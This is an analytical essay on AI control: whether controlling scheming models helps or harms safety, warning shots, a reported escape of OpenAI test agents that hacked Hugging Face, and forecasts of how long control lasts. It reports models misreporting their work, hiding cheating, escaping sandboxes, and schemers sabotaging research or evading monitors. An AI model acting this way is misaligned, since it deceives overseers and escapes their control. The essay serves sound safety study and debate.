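The commenter assumed that each billion roughly doubles the odds of surviving a stage. If the chance of surviving it is *s*, the odds are *s* to 1 − *s*, and doubling them multiplies the chance by

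2 / (1 + *s*)

A stage's chance of success, *s*, rises by a factor of only 1.05 if it starts at 90%, but by 1.98 if it starts at 1%. The overall chance is the product of the two stages' chances, so it rises by the same factor. Equal effort therefore always raises the overall chance more at the riskier stage, because the factor is larger when *s* is smaller.

With these figures, even perfect control would only raise the overall chance of survival from 0.9% to 1%. Spending the next billion on control would do more good only after spending on alignment had doubled the odds of surviving the later stage ten times, raising the chance from 1% to about 91%.

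The ranking reverses if the early stage is the riskier one. With a 60% risk from early AI and a 30% risk later, the overall chance of survival is 28%. Doubling the odds of surviving the early stage raises it to 40%, while doubling them at the later stage raises it to 33%. Control can also be the better choice when the risks are similar, if the effort needed to double the later odds would more than double the early ones.

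The formula also ignores the link between the stages. If control serves as a bridge by stopping early AIs from sabotaging alignment research, it lowers the later risk as well. In the commenter's example, control would match direct spending on alignment if it also raised the chance of surviving the later stage from 1% to about 1.9%. Slop threatens this benefit, because harmless early AIs that produce bad research leave the later risk unchanged, or increase it by reassuring people.

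### Dangerous enough to help

In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares raise another objection to getting AIs to do the alignment work. They argue that solving alignment probably takes a much deeper understanding of intelligence than scientists have gained in seventy years, and that an AI able to supply it would be smart enough to be dangerous, strategic and deceptive. They add that people would be very unlikely to tell a correct solution from an incorrect one, or an honest one from a trap.

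The claim about danger challenges control less than it seems to, because Redwood Research already expects useful AIs to be dangerous. It is betting only that they will be below the control limit, *L*. Yudkowsky and Soares would also need to show that the necessary AIs are above *L*.

Carlsmith, however, thinks an AI able to escape human control would probably also be able to do alignment research as well as top human experts. One reason is that rogue AIs would eventually have to solve alignment themselves, so that the AIs they build serve their aims. If he is right, somebody would have an AI capable of this research for at least some time before any loss of control. But an AI might be brilliant at hacking and poor at research. Redwood Research thinks AIs that could not yet fully automate safety work are unlikely to take over, but does not rule it out. Yudkowsky and Soares may also be right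 that research at the level of top human experts is not enough to align superintelligence. Carlsmith allows for that possibility, and in that case would consider leaving superintelligence unbuilt or using faster, enhanced human minds instead.

The claim about telling good plans from bad ones is more serious, and it applies to honest AIs too. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the field still can't do this for alignment plans, even though human researchers have had years to think about them with nobody trying to fool them. If developers reject every plan in which they see a flaw, the AI may keep proposing plans until one is too complicated for them to fault.

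They don't expect companies to respond well to plain warnings. In a story they find all too plausible, a young AI regularly tells its operators that it will betray them once it matures. The company decides that alarmist writing has contaminated the training data, and trains the AI to stop giving the warning.

### Research that people can judge

How much alignment research people can safely delegate to AIs depends on how much of it they can judge. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, they only have to check whether a measurement improved. In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, whether the mathematics is correct and what new predictions follow. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasting the distant future, they can do little except think about the claims, and they have a much weaker record of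 reaching agreement.

A lot of alignment research is normal science, such as experiments on how a model's behaviour changes with its training. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that people can judge this kind of research well enough to automate it. They could then use huge amounts of it to find better ways of judging the rest of alignment research. For example, AIs could help people look for faults in research, or researchers could study whether a model that is careful on tasks people can check is also careful on tasks they can't. He doesn't know how far such help can go, and he finds it hard to imagine it enabling average online gig workers to evaluate new work in string theory.

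This only partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares's objection. At the start, people only need to judge experiments that would improve their judgement, not recognise a finished solution to superintelligence. They will still eventually have to decide whether their judgement has improved enough for conceptual work, and that decision is itself hard to check.

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured because companies also want AIs to do other work that is hard to evaluate, and will invest in finding ways to evaluate it. The same difficulty could also slow down capability research. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is less reassured, because companies can ultimately measure progress in capability by revenue, or by the output of chips and electricity, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be wrong. Capability researchers can also fail and try again. The commenter concludes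 that capability research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment.

All this assumes the AIs are not scheming. Schemers could withhold good ideas or sabotage research in the areas people check least. Carlsmith discusses getting top-level alignment research out of them anyway, but he finds this quite scary and thinks it would probably need strong methods for judging the research itself. He also worries about more mundane failures, such as a company building an alignment MVP and then not giving it enough time or computing power.

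### When ten good papers mislead

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI develop the worry about slop in more detail in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They set scheming aside to see what could go wrong without it. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI helps people estimate the chance that the next is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the company puts the next generation to work, and that generation helps assess the one after it. A mistakenly low estimate could put a hostile AI in charge of the research.

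In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. But a mistake about a dangerous AI may be discovered too late to correct, which is Yudkowsky's worry about the first critical try.

Some errors could survive even if every piece of research was sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers which each provide evidence that the next AI is not scheming, but which all depend on one unproven theory of how AIs behave. Some illustrative numbers show how much this can matter. Say that researchers start out thinking there is a 50% chance of scheming, and that each result is twice as likely if the AI is not scheming. Ten independent results of this kind would lower the chance to about 0.1%. But if there is still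 a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and the results are worthless in that case, the chance of scheming is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

That is about fifty times the first figure, though nobody made a mistake in any of the ten papers.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in research by AIs to be harder to find than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and they can produce more work than people have time to read. AIs may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an AI setting up a test for scheming might choose a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Eventually, the AIs' arguments may become too hard for people to follow.

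One possible remedy is to split a hard question into easier ones that people can answer. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but current methods assume that the answers are easy to combine, and the ten papers show why they may not be. Another possible remedy is to train AIs on similar tasks that people can judge, and hope that the skill carries over to the hard ones. To know whether it has, researchers would have to predict how the training generalises or find a way to judge the hard tasks.

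### Proofs that a computer can check

Wentworth's argument implies that AIs will do some kinds of research better than others. A commenter asked whether people would recognise slop by then, since they would also be trying their AIs on problems with checkable answers. Wentworth replied that he expected the same AIs to make real breakthroughs in other fields and produce slop in alignment. Training rewards whatever gets a high score, and where evaluators make predictable mistakes, an answer that exploits those mistakes can score higher than a good one.

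AIs have now made breakthroughs in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how well computers can approximate the best answer to certain hard questions. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, described it in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). His *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reported that in the following month Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s. All of these proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks each logical step.

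These successes show that AIs can produce more than slop. But proofs checked in Lean are about the least prone to slop of any research, because Lean rejects a wrong proof however convincing it looks. The successes fit both Wentworth's prediction and Carlsmith's view that people should begin with research they can check, so they don't show which of the two is right about research that is harder to check. They help anyone who hopes to turn part of alignment into mathematics, though someone would still have to judge whether a theorem describes a real AI.

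AI research is a less clear-cut case. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This is strong evidence that AIs can do a large amount of useful research while people still supervise them. But Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, and it covers AI research in general. Ryan Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AIs are especially good at AI research and development partly because it is "pretty verifiable". Claude's share of that work therefore doesn't show that it can do the conceptual part of safety research equally well.

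### Work that is hard to check

The most detailed account of how models do on harder-to-check work is Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), which draws on Greenblatt's own use of them. He writes that models often oversell their work, play down problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. For example, when he gave Claude Opus 4.5 a small research project, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its report. On one task, he asked a model to merge several approaches and describe how they differed. One approach was blatantly cheating, which made its results look much better. The model knew this and said so as soon as he asked, but hadn't mentioned it before then.

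Greenblatt suspects that training on tasks that are hard to grade rewarded these models for appearing to succeed. He doesn't think they were scheming. He worries most that AIs are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where checking is hard. If that continues, it will hold back safety research more than capability research and make a handover much more dangerous.

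A commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that an AI as good at alignment research as the commenter would know when it was producing slop. Wentworth disagreed, because a model that imitates a mediocre researcher has no particular reason to think about what a better one would write. Greenblatt's experience partly supports both views. His models often admitted the faults when he asked directly, so some of the information was available, but he had to know what to ask. On tasks that were very hard to check, the models often seemed to be barely trying.

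Having one AI review another's work helped only partly. Reviewers usually gave a fair picture in simple cases, but in other cases they believed the first AI's report that it had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when their instructions described the exact kind of cheating to look for. Greenblatt solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one with prompts and checks he designed for the purpose. He doesn't think he could have done this without human judgement.

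His evidence is limited because it comes mostly from his own experience with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models. He also deliberately gave the two models unusual tasks near the limit of their abilities. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests by the companies themselves with similar results. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of cases. But the testers knew the right answers to these tasks, so slop that fools everybody would not show up in these tests.

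Greenblatt thought it about 70% likely that within a year the behaviour he saw would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using AIs, on tasks that were similarly difficult for the models available by then. He gave a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. Companies have a commercial reason to fix it, since nobody wants to pay for unfinished work. But he thought similar problems were very likely to persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and checking the work may be nearly as hard as doing it. Much of the strategy and conceptual research in a handover is like this.

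He now thinks the most likely future when AIs fully automate AI research is one he calls "Slopolis", where even very capable AIs do sloppy work and make it look good. He considers this worry close to Wentworth's, but is more hopeful that some employees at AI companies will notice the problem and that people can do something about it. He would also worry much more about scheming if developers let models do more of their reasoning in a form people can't read, which he thinks is likely.

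Researchers can at least measure part of the problem. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AIs the notes and code from research projects that people finished after the AIs' training data ends, and seeing whether they reach the right conclusions. They also suggest using tasks that an expert can judge but a beginner can't. The beginner would evaluate an AI's work with whatever help the researchers want to test, and the expert would check how often the beginner was fooled.

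## Could control make a later catastrophe more likely?

Even if controlled AIs do useful safety research, control could have side effects that outweigh the value of that research. It might prevent small disasters that people would have learned from. Critics also fear that it will let companies build dangerous AIs sooner and train those AIs to hide what they are doing.

### Warnings that never come

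In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), Jan Kulveit expects control to make little difference if alignment goes reasonably well. If alignment fails, he thinks control may prevent medium-sized incidents that would have served as warning shots, meaning visible but survivable accidents that move people to act. The only incidents left would be those too minor to change anything and full takeovers. He offers this mostly as a guess.

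His main reason is that the world is already hard for any single agent to take over; overthrowing the Chinese government, for example, is not easy. He thinks most of the hostile AIs that control could stop would have failed anyway, but in public. When a company stops an attempt privately, he expects it to announce vaguely that its safety systems worked as designed, because the full details could threaten the company's existence.

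One commenter thought it "naïvely evil" to knowingly let a medium-sized catastrophe happen. Kulveit replied with the analogy of a dam that holds back yearly, five-year and ten-year floods, but is too small for a fifty-year flood and might even burst and make it worse. People feel safe and build houses close to the river, so the big flood does more damage than it would have without the dam.

Some invented numbers show when this happens. Suppose that ten houses stand by the river and their owners always rebuild. A moderate flood destroys them all once every ten years on average, and a huge flood once every fifty. Without a dam, the town's average yearly loss is

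10/10 + 10/50 = 1.2 houses

With the dam, only the huge floods get through, and the loss falls to 0.2 houses a year. But if the dam encourages people to build until there are 100 houses, the loss rises to 2 a year. Above 60 houses, the dam does more harm than good. A town that bans building by the river keeps the whole benefit, so the comparison is a better argument for restricting what companies do when they rely on AI control than for going without it.

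The commenter replied that some houses are already there, and that Kulveit would leave them unprotected because of a mistake he expects other people to make later. Kulveit said he was not asking anyone to create warning shots deliberately, but the commenter was objecting to the choice not to prevent them.

### Who learns of a caught attempt

Greenblatt took the worry seriously but doubted that it makes control harmful overall. Control includes looking for misbehaviour, and he would be surprised if the best way to get evidence of misalignment were to avoid looking for it. Kulveit's argument depends on incidents that control would prevent, that would provoke a strong response, and that carry little risk of disaster. The clearest case Greenblatt could think of was an AI able to escape and do obvious damage but far too weak to take over. He thought this unlikely, because an AI that plans ahead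 would wait until it had a plausible chance of taking over.

He expects a power-seeking AI to do things that outsiders would not notice. It might run an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company, sabotage research or manipulate people. If the company doesn't catch this, probably nobody will. The exception is an escape, which might provoke a much stronger response if people discovered it late, though it could also go unnoticed.

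Kulveit expects a fairly smooth range of incidents from small to large. He thinks secret power-seeking is much harder than the open kind, so even quite clever AIs will make mistakes, and he would rather weak AIs made them. He pointed to Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that alarmed some users in 2023, and guessed that proper control would have prevented the episode. Greenblatt didn't think Sydney had done much to move society. He also asked whether Kulveit would favour releasing very capable models for anyone to download and run, since this should produce more warnings than an escape would. Greenblatt expected such a release to kill a great many people and make slowing down nearly impossible.

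Greenblatt and Kulveit disagreed mainly about who "we" refers to in the claim that "we" caught an AI. Greenblatt meant the AI company. Kulveit answered that the public and a company's safety team are different groups, and that he did not expect a company to do anything as drastic as shutting down because it had caught its new model. He compared this to aviation, where governments acted on known problems only after people had died. Another participant thought OpenAI's published principles could allow it to keep using, in restricted settings, a model it knew was scheming.

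Greenblatt also has doubts about what catching a model scheming would achieve. In *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, he calls it "a bit obviously insane" to carry on with an AI that is plainly scheming, but concedes that people might. He also doubts that researchers could build reliable countermeasures from a single caught example, and puts more hope in a serious response from society. Habryka expected that the evidence would not be airtight and that commercial pressure would continue.

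### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 tested some of these predictions. While OpenAI was internally testing AI agents' hacking ability, the agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This appears to be the incident that Christiano compares to an attempted takeover. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and that on 16 July it announced the attack. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July and told the public two days later.

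The incident was public and did limited damage, so it resembles what Kulveit had in mind. Better control would probably have prevented it. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*, the monitoring in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the agents seem to have been trying to get a better result on their test, not to gain power. Greenblatt was less worried about damage that isn't part of a strategy for gaining power, and had asked whether Kulveit was thinking of that kind.

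The political response also gives Kulveit some support. Fortune (2026) reported that people had often dismissed earlier warnings as hypothetical or alarmist, and that some experts thought policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI." In September, after several incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new safety rules. Some of these rules had been in a bill he vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The November recommendations included independent testing throughout a model's development, wider reporting of incidents, and a power for the state to order a dangerous model shut down, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

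The break-in was not the only cause. Lawfare points out that the American government was already restricting advanced models in June, and a researcher's alarming resignation from Anthropic added to the pressure in September. President Trump still wanted to speed up AI development and called talk of a slowdown a "conspiracy".

Events inside OpenAI before the incident suggest that private warnings have less effect. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* cites a letter from state attorneys general about earlier "red flags" at the company, including an agent that had written notes to help its successors break out. Despite these signs, OpenAI ran the July tests without enough monitoring. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raises the possibility that OpenAI confessed only because the police were investigating, and that other incidents like it remain unknown to the public. But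 OpenAI later gave two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research access to information about the incident for six days. They published a 91-page report, according to the newsletter Platformer, so evidence from inside a company can reach the public if the company allows it.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, now partly determines who finds out when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. An analysis for the California Assembly lists such deception as a "critical safety incident" if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The law firm Goodwin (2025) says the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A large developer has 15 days to report such an incident to the state. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), says these reports are exempt from public-records requests.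 The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reports that the public will get only yearly reports, starting in 2027, that combine the incidents and leave out names.

Officials might therefore learn of a serious attempt that a company caught, but voters would probably not learn which company or what its model had tried to do. Publishing such attempts more widely would answer much of Kulveit's objection without giving up control, because an attempt caught before it did damage could then serve as a warning. Publication would not make companies act on what they catch, however. OpenAI responded to the July incident with tighter isolation and better monitoring, which should make a repeat less likely and also harder for outsiders to see.

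### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) make a more general case against safety measures that only postpone failure in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before falling, so a fall that would have broken a few bones might instead kill her. They think it would be irresponsible to give her the chalk.

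Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. With safety measures, people should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure than without them.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

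It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues call this conclusion counterintuitive and invite readers to find the faulty premise. They don't extend the argument to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, does not obviously make them more dangerous over time.

Control fits the third premise well because it is supposed to prevent failures by AIs up to the control limit. Any failure that still occurs will probably involve a stronger AI.

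Whether the delay is worth having depends on how much the safeguard lowers the chance of failure. Let *p* be that chance without the safeguard and *q* the chance with it. If the delay makes the harm ten times larger, the safeguard reduces the expected harm only if

10 × *q* < *p*

so it has to cut the chance of failure to below a tenth of what it was. Suppose that without the safeguard there is a 50% chance of a failure that kills 10,000 people, which makes 5,000 expected deaths. With the safeguard, a failure would kill 100,000. Cutting the chance from 50% to 20% sounds like a great improvement, but it raises the expected deaths to 20,000. The safeguard helps only if the chance falls below 5%.

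If failure is certain, *p* and *q* are both 100% and the safeguard can only do harm. The calculation also assumes that the harm keeps growing. Once a climber is high enough for any fall to kill her, more chalk can't make the fall worse. Cappelen and colleagues accept this about climbers but doubt that the harm from AI has a maximum, since AI could do worse things than kill everyone.

### Three ways to resist the argument

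Optimists deny that failure is certain, because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Making disasters rarer isn't enough, because the longer the wait, the more powerful AI will be when the next one comes. Cappelen and colleagues think optimists face several obstacles. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Safety also requires more and more precision as it approaches perfection, while random damage requires none. AI could help improve the safeguards, but even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance.

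Others accept that failure will happen and try to reduce the harm it does, as a net under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues call this mitigation. They expect it to meet the same obstacles, and they add that undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it. But they grant that some measures help prevent failure and also reduce its harm. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, and she could also grab them to slow her fall, so a fall from higher up might hurt her less. A reliable way to shut down a misbehaving model might work the same way.

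Holists object that the argument looks only at the first failure. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, yet doing so is obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village but think AI may be different, because an early disaster could lead people to protect themselves better against later ones.

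That answer makes their argument depend on much the same question as Kulveit's. A fall ends a climb, but an AI disaster ends AI development only if people respond by stopping. Preventing an early disaster is like saving the village if people would have carried on regardless, and more like handing over the chalk if they would have stopped.

### Is failure inevitable?

A constant risk does make failure almost certain in the long run. With a 10% chance of disaster every year, the chance of at least one disaster in 20 years is

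1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

But if the risk starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance that a disaster ever happens is only about 19%. Supporters of control as a bridge hope for this kind of decline. Anyone who argues that failure is certain is assuming that the decline won't come in time.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine four "survival stories", ways humanity might escape destruction by AI. In two of them, AI never becomes powerful enough to do this, because of scientific obstacles or because people ban the research. In another, powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. In the last, people can reliably detect and disable the AIs that would try.

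Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne admit that nobody can be completely sure of an AI Armageddon, since a superintelligence might ignore people much as people ignore ants. Their first premise could still be true, because a disaster with 10,000 deaths is far likelier than human extinction. But the argument is most alarming when the later failure is extinction, and that is where certainty is hardest to defend. A reader also complained that the paper overlooks halting development, the safety measure that Yudkowsky favours. If development stopped while AI was still weak, there would be no need to control a more powerful system. Their paper does mention a decision not to build very powerful AI as a reply worth exploring, but doesn't pursue it.

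### Speeding up the wrong research

Control could also lead to dangerous AI sooner. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding and advance faster. Habryka expects companies to use controlled AIs mainly for capability research. He also thinks control researchers will keep wanting stronger models, because these do more useful work and provide more evidence about scheming.

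A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* argues that faster alignment research doesn't help if work on superintelligence speeds up just as much. Suppose people need 20 more years to solve alignment and 10 to build superintelligence. If AIs speed up both kinds of research tenfold, alignment will take two years and superintelligence one. Superintelligence still comes first, and people have less time to react. Alignment would come first only if AIs sped up alignment research more than twice as much as work on superintelligence.

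One reply, apparently from Shlegeris, was that this is a fairly general argument against anything that gives AI developers more options. He added that its generality does not make it wrong.

A narrower reply separates two ways of getting more research out of AIs. One is to find ways to check the work of honest but unreliable AIs, which would help every field. The other is to stop scheming AIs from sabotaging their work, which speeds up the development of superintelligence only to the extent that schemers would have sabotaged it. And as Greenblatt told Habryka, preventing escapes doesn't obviously help capability research at all.

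The strength of this reply depends on which research schemers would sabotage. If they mainly held back safety research, as some in the thread expect, control would mostly help safety. But a superintelligence could wipe out earlier AIs along with people, as one participant pointed out, so a schemer might also have reason to slow capability research. Another participant replied that poor work may be harder to hide in capability research because it has clearer measures of success.

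An objector still worried about a future in which scheming is so obvious that companies can't get useful research out of their AIs. Control would then remove that obstacle and make smarter AIs more profitable. The narrower reply doesn't address this case, because the work that sabotage would have blocked includes building stronger models.

### Teaching a model to hide

Habryka fears that when a company catches a model misbehaving and trains it to stop, the training will mostly teach the model to deceive better. In the story he thinks most likely, an AI keeps trying to break out, and the company, which wants useful work, trains it to stop. The AI then does a little work grudgingly while still thinking about escape, so the company trains it harder and ends up with "a really competent schemer". Christiano has seen something milder in models that learned to cheat more cleverly after developers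 penalised their cheating.

Greenblatt agreed that this kind of training would probably teach a schemer what its overseers can detect. He also expected it to shift the model's goals somewhat in the right direction and make the model more cautious in general. How large each effect would be in practice is an open question.

Suppose that a model makes 100 attempts at misconduct, and its overseers catch 90 and miss 10. After training, it makes only 20 attempts but hides them better, and the overseers catch 8. Detected incidents have fallen by 91%, but undetected ones have risen from 10 to 12. If training had left the model no better at hiding, the overseers would have missed only 2 of the 20. The company would find it hard to tell from its records alone which of these had happened.

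Greenblatt's main answer was that a company doesn't have to train the model this way. It can use the caught attempts to improve the monitor instead. If misconduct is rare, say once in 100 requests, the company can discard the bad output and ask the model again. The team that tests the safety measures can also assume that the model has practiced evading them, although Greenblatt conceded that such practice would reduce the safety margin considerably.

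This works less well if attempts are frequent. Greenblatt said that a company whose AI tried to escape on half of all requests would definitely have to train against that behavior, and he hoped the company would also reconsider what it was doing. He expected attempts to be rare. Habryka asked why a schemer with the same goals and the same information would try to escape on one occasion and not another.

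### Work without consent

Another objection is that control may wrong the AIs. A commenter on Wentworth's essay, whom others address as Lucius, said that building a vast apparatus of surveillance and enslavement to get work out of misaligned AIs could be a "moral horror". He would in principle accept some horror in a desperate situation, but not if the plan was unlikely to save anyone.

Someone, apparently at Redwood Research, replied that these control techniques are morally troubling only if it is wrong to frustrate an AI's wish to take over. But the same person thought it important to learn what AIs want and to satisfy it where possible, for example by storing a model so that people can compensate it later. They said it would be "a pretty bad situation" if an AI refused to work even for the best payment on offer.

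Greenblatt would like the AIs' consent, and he thinks it rightly seems "decently evil" to use AIs that really don't want to work. Asking them is not enough, since a schemer would probably say it was happy to help. He suggested that companies appoint staff to talk to AIs about their preferences, perhaps starting with one part-time welfare officer. These staff should be separate from the safety staff, because Habryka worried that an AI might complain about its privacy or dignity in order to divide the people overseeing it.

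Both of them discussed paying AIs for good work, or for not betraying people. An AI has reason to accept a deal if it values the deal more than its chance of taking over. Suppose it values a takeover at 100 and expects an attempt to succeed 10% of the time, which makes the attempt worth 10. People offer it something it values at 20, but it thinks they are only 30% likely to pay, so the offer is worth 6 and the AI refuses. If control cuts its chance of success to 5%, the attempt is worth 5 and the AI should accept. Control can therefore make deals possible, but it does so by weakening the AI's bargaining position, which won't reassure people who object to forced labour.

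Greenblatt thought it plausible that people could make an AI at least 30% confident that it would be paid. Habryka was less hopeful, because people who will probably lose control of the future have little to promise. An AI with unlimited ambitions might not want anything people could reasonably give it.

Deals with AIs could also remove warning shots, as a reader suggested in an exchange published by the research organisation Forethought. If the weaker AIs all accept payment, the only AIs that rebel will be those that nobody can stop. The reply was that people could pay an AI to reveal convincing evidence that it or other AIs are misaligned. This would warn the public much as an accident would, but without the damage.

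### Control and other partial measures

Several of these charges also apply to safety work other than control. Another commenter on Wentworth's essay worried that preventing minor disasters would keep people from becoming alarmed, and someone replied that the same argument applies to alignment research. The commenter agreed that it applies to most work on making present models behave well, but thought that much of this work also makes progress on the underlying problem. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) similarly argues that much alignment work hastens catastrophic capabilities.

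Kulveit doesn't think his objection covers all alignment research, because some methods are more likely than others to keep working on stronger AIs. For the same reason, he is more hopeful about containment based on theory or formal methods. His objection and the climbing argument both apply to any measure that works on weak AIs but fails on strong ones. That may include much of today's alignment training. Alignment training is also more open than control to the charge that it teaches concealment, because it has to change the model, while a company that relies on control can often leave a model's training alone after catching it misbehaving.

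The complaint about lost warnings still applies more strongly to control than to successful alignment. If training removes a model's hostile aims, people lose a warning about a danger that no longer exists in that model. Control leaves the aims in place and keeps the evidence of them inside the company, unless somebody publishes it. The moral objection also applies mainly to control, since an aligned AI might be glad to do the work.

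## How long could control last, and could slower AI development extend it?

Because control leaves a hostile model's aims in place, it protects people only until models pass the control limit. If capability doubles at a steady rate and the limit stays where it is, the time remaining is

time left = doubling time × log₂(control limit ÷ present capability)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between present models and the limit. For example, if the limit is eight times present capability, models will reach it after three doublings.

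### A worked example

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

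Suppose that models become uncontrollable once they can do tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. The time left is then

3.6 × log₂(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 9.5 months

If AIs become uncontrollable at a working year of 2,000 hours, control would last about 22 months. This limit is twelve times as high as the first but adds only about 13 months. Each doubling of the limit adds 3.6 months, however much work it takes to achieve, whereas halving the speed of progress doubles all the time that remains.

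The doubling time itself has become shorter. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated it at about 196 days over its whole record and 131 days for the period since 2023. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, so the comparison with 3.6 months is rough, but the choice of figure makes a large difference:

| Doubling time | Limit at 167 hours | Limit at 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 9.5 months | 22 months |
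| 4.3 months (January estimate, since 2023) | 11 months | 27 months |
| 6.5 months (January estimate, whole record) | 17 months | 40 months |
| 7.2 months (half the present speed) | 19 months | 45 months |

If the doubling time keeps shrinking, even the times in the top row are too long. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the two limits would last about 8.7 and 17 months. The doublings would come so close together that no limit, however high, could last longer than 36 months while the pattern continued.

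### What task length leaves out

Nobody knows where the control limit lies, for the same reasons that any upper bound on ability is hard to establish. The working month and the working year are only examples. Task length also doesn't measure a model's ability to defeat oversight. A model might complete very long programming tasks but be bad at hiding what it does, or the reverse.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several other misreadings. A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and computer security, and they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people timed for comparison were skilled but new to each task. A model also does not have an even chance of success on every task near its time horizon. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes,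 always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Models do worse where the work needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This could be a problem for the control agenda, because if skills like hacking improve faster than judgement, models may reach the control limit before they can do the conceptual part of safety research. But a hostile model may also need judgement, for example to decide when an attack is likely to succeed.

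Real research is also messier than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run models. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters who extend METR's trend greatly overestimate what AIs can do in practice. He adds that the overestimate is growing, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

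Starting the formula from 3 hours instead of 27, with the same limit and doubling time, postpones the deadline substantially, by about 11 months, but does not remove it. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, up from 23% of tasks half as long in March, so the task length they could handle at that level of success more than doubled in seven months. A hostile model could also choose an attack made up of the well-defined technical work that AIs do best.

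Better safety measures would raise the limit while models improve. If the limit has a doubling time of its own, the formula becomes

time left = log₂(control limit ÷ present capability) ÷ (1/*c* − 1/*k*)

where *c* is the doubling time of capability and *k* that of the limit. In the working-month example, a limit that doubles every 7.2 months would last about 19 months instead of 9.5. A limit that doubles every 3.6 months would last indefinitely, which is roughly what optimists about control hope for. But if models become harder to monitor and the limit halves every year, only about 7 months remain.

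### AI that speeds up AI research

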